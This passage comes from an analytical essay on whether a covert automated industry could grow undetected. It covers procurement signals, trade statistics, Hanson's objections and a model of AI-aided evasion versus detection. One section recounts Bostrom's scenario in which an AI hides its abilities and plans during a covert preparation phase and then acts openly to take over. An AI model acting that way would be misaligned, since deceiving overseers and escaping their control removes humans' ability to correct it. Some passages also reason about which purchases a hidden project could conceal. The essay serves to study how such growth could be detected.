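A government can supply a secret project with materials it already owns. During the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of its uranium separators, because copper was scarce. An analyst watching the silver market would have seen no purchase. But private companies still shaped the metal and wound the coils, so people outside the government handled it. Iraq later made much of the equipment for its own uranium separators but bought most of the copper conductor abroad.

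Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers. China would be in the strongest position. It makes nearly all the world's gallium and most of its magnets, so watching these small markets, which might reveal a machine industry elsewhere, would be much less useful for detecting a Chinese one. Foreign buyers might notice only that China was exporting less, which they could attribute to export controls.

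Chips would be more of a problem. The highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to at least 320,000 H100s, which would cover the example industry's twelfth doubling but possibly not its thirteenth. Using all of it would also leave Huawei's usual customers without chips, and they would look for replacements abroad or on the black market. Similarly, if a state diverts any other material from its civilian industry, imports rise, exports fall or stocks shrink unless someone consumes less. Civilian buyers would place many of the resulting orders, and they might not know that they were supposed to keep them secret.

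In principle, an analyst could also check whether a country's industrial accounts add up. The economist Wassily Leontief developed tables of what industries buy from one another, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Even accounts that accurate would reveal the industry late. China makes about half of the world's steel, and the example industry would use roughly 2 percent of China's output in its nineteenth doubling. The state hiding the project also compiles the accounts, and they take years to prepare, so the latest detailed American tables cover 2017.

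Hiding a facility in an unusual place can require unusual purchases. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a leading AI model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The project would need large pressure vessels, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. It would also need ships that can lay power cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these exist. Teague and colleagues consider this route comparatively unlikely, since a state could hide the computers underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. They also warn that more shipyards could learn to make the vessels.

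### Orders placed during an open boom

Binder expects an open race to build automated factories if AI learns to do all human work. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, and electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today, and primary metals' share is 11 times. A hidden machine industry would need the same goods, so its orders would look normal.

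The thresholds calculated so far assume that the rest of the world hardly grows. Suppose a hidden project buys 0.1 percent of the world's machine tools and doubles its orders every year. If world output stays the same, the project's share passes 1 percent after 3.3 years. If world output doubles every two years, this takes 6.6 years. If it doubles every year, the share never rises. In that last case, statistics and prices would be almost useless for finding the project, even after it had become very large in absolute terms.

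Individual records would still be useful, because each machine has a seller, a buyer and a delivery address, and an honest company can show an inspector where its machines are. An investigator could compare a buyer's orders with its floor space and electricity supply, as with the servers in the Supermicro indictment. The investigator could also check the buyer's sales. An industry that uses all its output to build more of itself has many suppliers but no customers, which is unusual in an economy that consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. This test would produce more false alarms during a boom, when Binder expects competition to push honest owners to reinvest most of their output too.

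None of these checks would help much if a well-known company bought the machines openly and lied only about what it did with them. The purchase records would be complete and accurate, so inspectors would have to look at how the company used the machines.

A boom also limits what a hidden project can achieve. If the project remains at 0.1 percent of world industry, it is not close to overtaking its rivals. It would matter mainly if its owner could do serious damage with a small share, for example by making weapons that others couldn't defend against.

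### Could a hidden industry outgrow the world?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known version of this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, an AI that has become much better than people at planning goes through a covert preparation phase, hiding its abilities and plans while it gains strength, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. In one of his examples, microscopic factories spread thinly around the world before they begin to produce weapons.

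Microscopic factories would need almost complete closure, since nobody could deliver chips to each of them. Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) had already criticised that idea, arguing that control over individual atoms would not be enough because the device would also have to automate all of manufacturing, including quality control, waste and recovery from errors. With ordinary machines, a covert phase could plausibly cover the first dozen doublings or so, after which chip purchases would be hard to conceal. But an AI might gain power by stealing data or persuading people, without building any factories, so low closure is a much weaker argument against Bostrom's scenario as a whole than against secret industrial growth.

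The economist Hanson doubted that a small group could grow "at-first-quietly" until it could take over everything. He pointed out that innovation in one place depends on advances everywhere else, and that isolated regions used to grow more slowly than connected ones. He accepted that self-sufficiency was physically possible but expected people to find it too expensive.

A group that wanted secrecy might accept slower growth, so it matters how much isolation would slow it down. If its doubling time rose from one year to two, the example industry would take 52 years to double 26 times, instead of 26 years. An open rival that doubled every year would double in size relative to it every two years. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if other countries are also building machine industries. It is weaker if they are not, because an industry that doubled every five years would still grow faster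 than the world economy, which by his figures had been doubling about every 15 years.

Trade also limits how long the industry can grow faster than its suppliers. If it must always buy one essential part, it can double only about 6.6 times between buying 1 percent of the world's supply of that part and buying all of it. After that, it can grow only as fast as the suppliers do. Higher closure makes the industry larger at both points but doesn't change the number of doublings between them.

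Binder calculates a doubling time of about 1.2 years for an economy with no trade, even after allowing for costlier mining and construction delays. This does not refute Hanson, because the calculation includes all 398 industries in the tables and relies on the assumption Hanson disputes, that a very small copy of the economy would work as well as the original. The NASA team's unanswered question about minimum size is the same disagreement in engineering terms, and nobody has yet built anything that would settle it.

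Forethought, a research organisation, has mostly considered growth on the scale of a country. Its *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological progress. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder discusses why scarce raw materials wouldn't be a hard barrier and why competition makes restraint unstable. Hanson's objection is weaker for a large country, which already has most of the industries it would need. But growth on that scale would be very hard to hide, and the scenario doesn't depend on hiding it. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair,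 and it applies even more to a secret industrial explosion, since none of this work calculates how fast an industry could grow while avoiding attention.

### Does AI help buyers or detectors more?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a similar contest between states that want secret nuclear weapons and the agencies trying to catch them. AI could help a state design equipment without experienced engineers. Combined with 3D printing, it could also help the state make parts at home that it would otherwise import, raising its closure. The agencies can use AI to search trade, financial and shipping records for suspicious patterns.

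The model gives each side a score. Detectors start ahead, at 50 to 20. The evaders' score rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial companies keep improving AI whether or not anyone wants a bomb. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade their methods after a crisis. The gap between the scores determines the chance of catching a secret program, which never falls below 10 percent. States start about one program every 20 years, or half a program per decade. In one version they also start more programs once evaders are far ahead. The expected number of undetected programs in ten years is:

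| Doubling time of evaders' technology | Usual upgrades | Large early investment in detection | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Large investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

At the slowest rate, investment in detection removes nearly all the risk. At the fastest rate, it delays the point at which evaders pull ahead by only about four months, so it achieves almost nothing unless the number of attempts can change. This result depends heavily on the assumed limits. Even with the investment, the detectors' score never exceeds 82, while the evaders' can reach 120. If AI improved detection as steadily as it improved evasion, the outcome could be very different. Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic, not a forecast, and nobody has measured either score.

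They also wrongly state that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest case. In their formula, the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, which would fall only from 0.90 to 0.85, so the risk would fall by about 6 percent.

The model suits a bomb program better than a machine industry because it allows only one chance to detect each program. A growing industry has to keep buying, and its purchases get larger. If outsiders had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the industry during each doubling, its chance of getting through 16 doublings unnoticed would be about 19 percent.

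AI should first help those searching procurement records for covert growth. Their main difficulty in searching millions of shipments was the number of honest firms that people had to clear by hand, and AI agents could do much of that work. A buyer could use AI to produce more convincing paperwork, but the paperwork would still have to match the records of suppliers, banks and customs offices. The advantage would shift to the industry as AI helped it make more of its own parts, because those parts would not appear in procurement records.

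Those trying to detect covert industrial growth could easily waste their early advantage. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software may sit unused for years because of commercial secrecy, testing requirements and bureaucracy.
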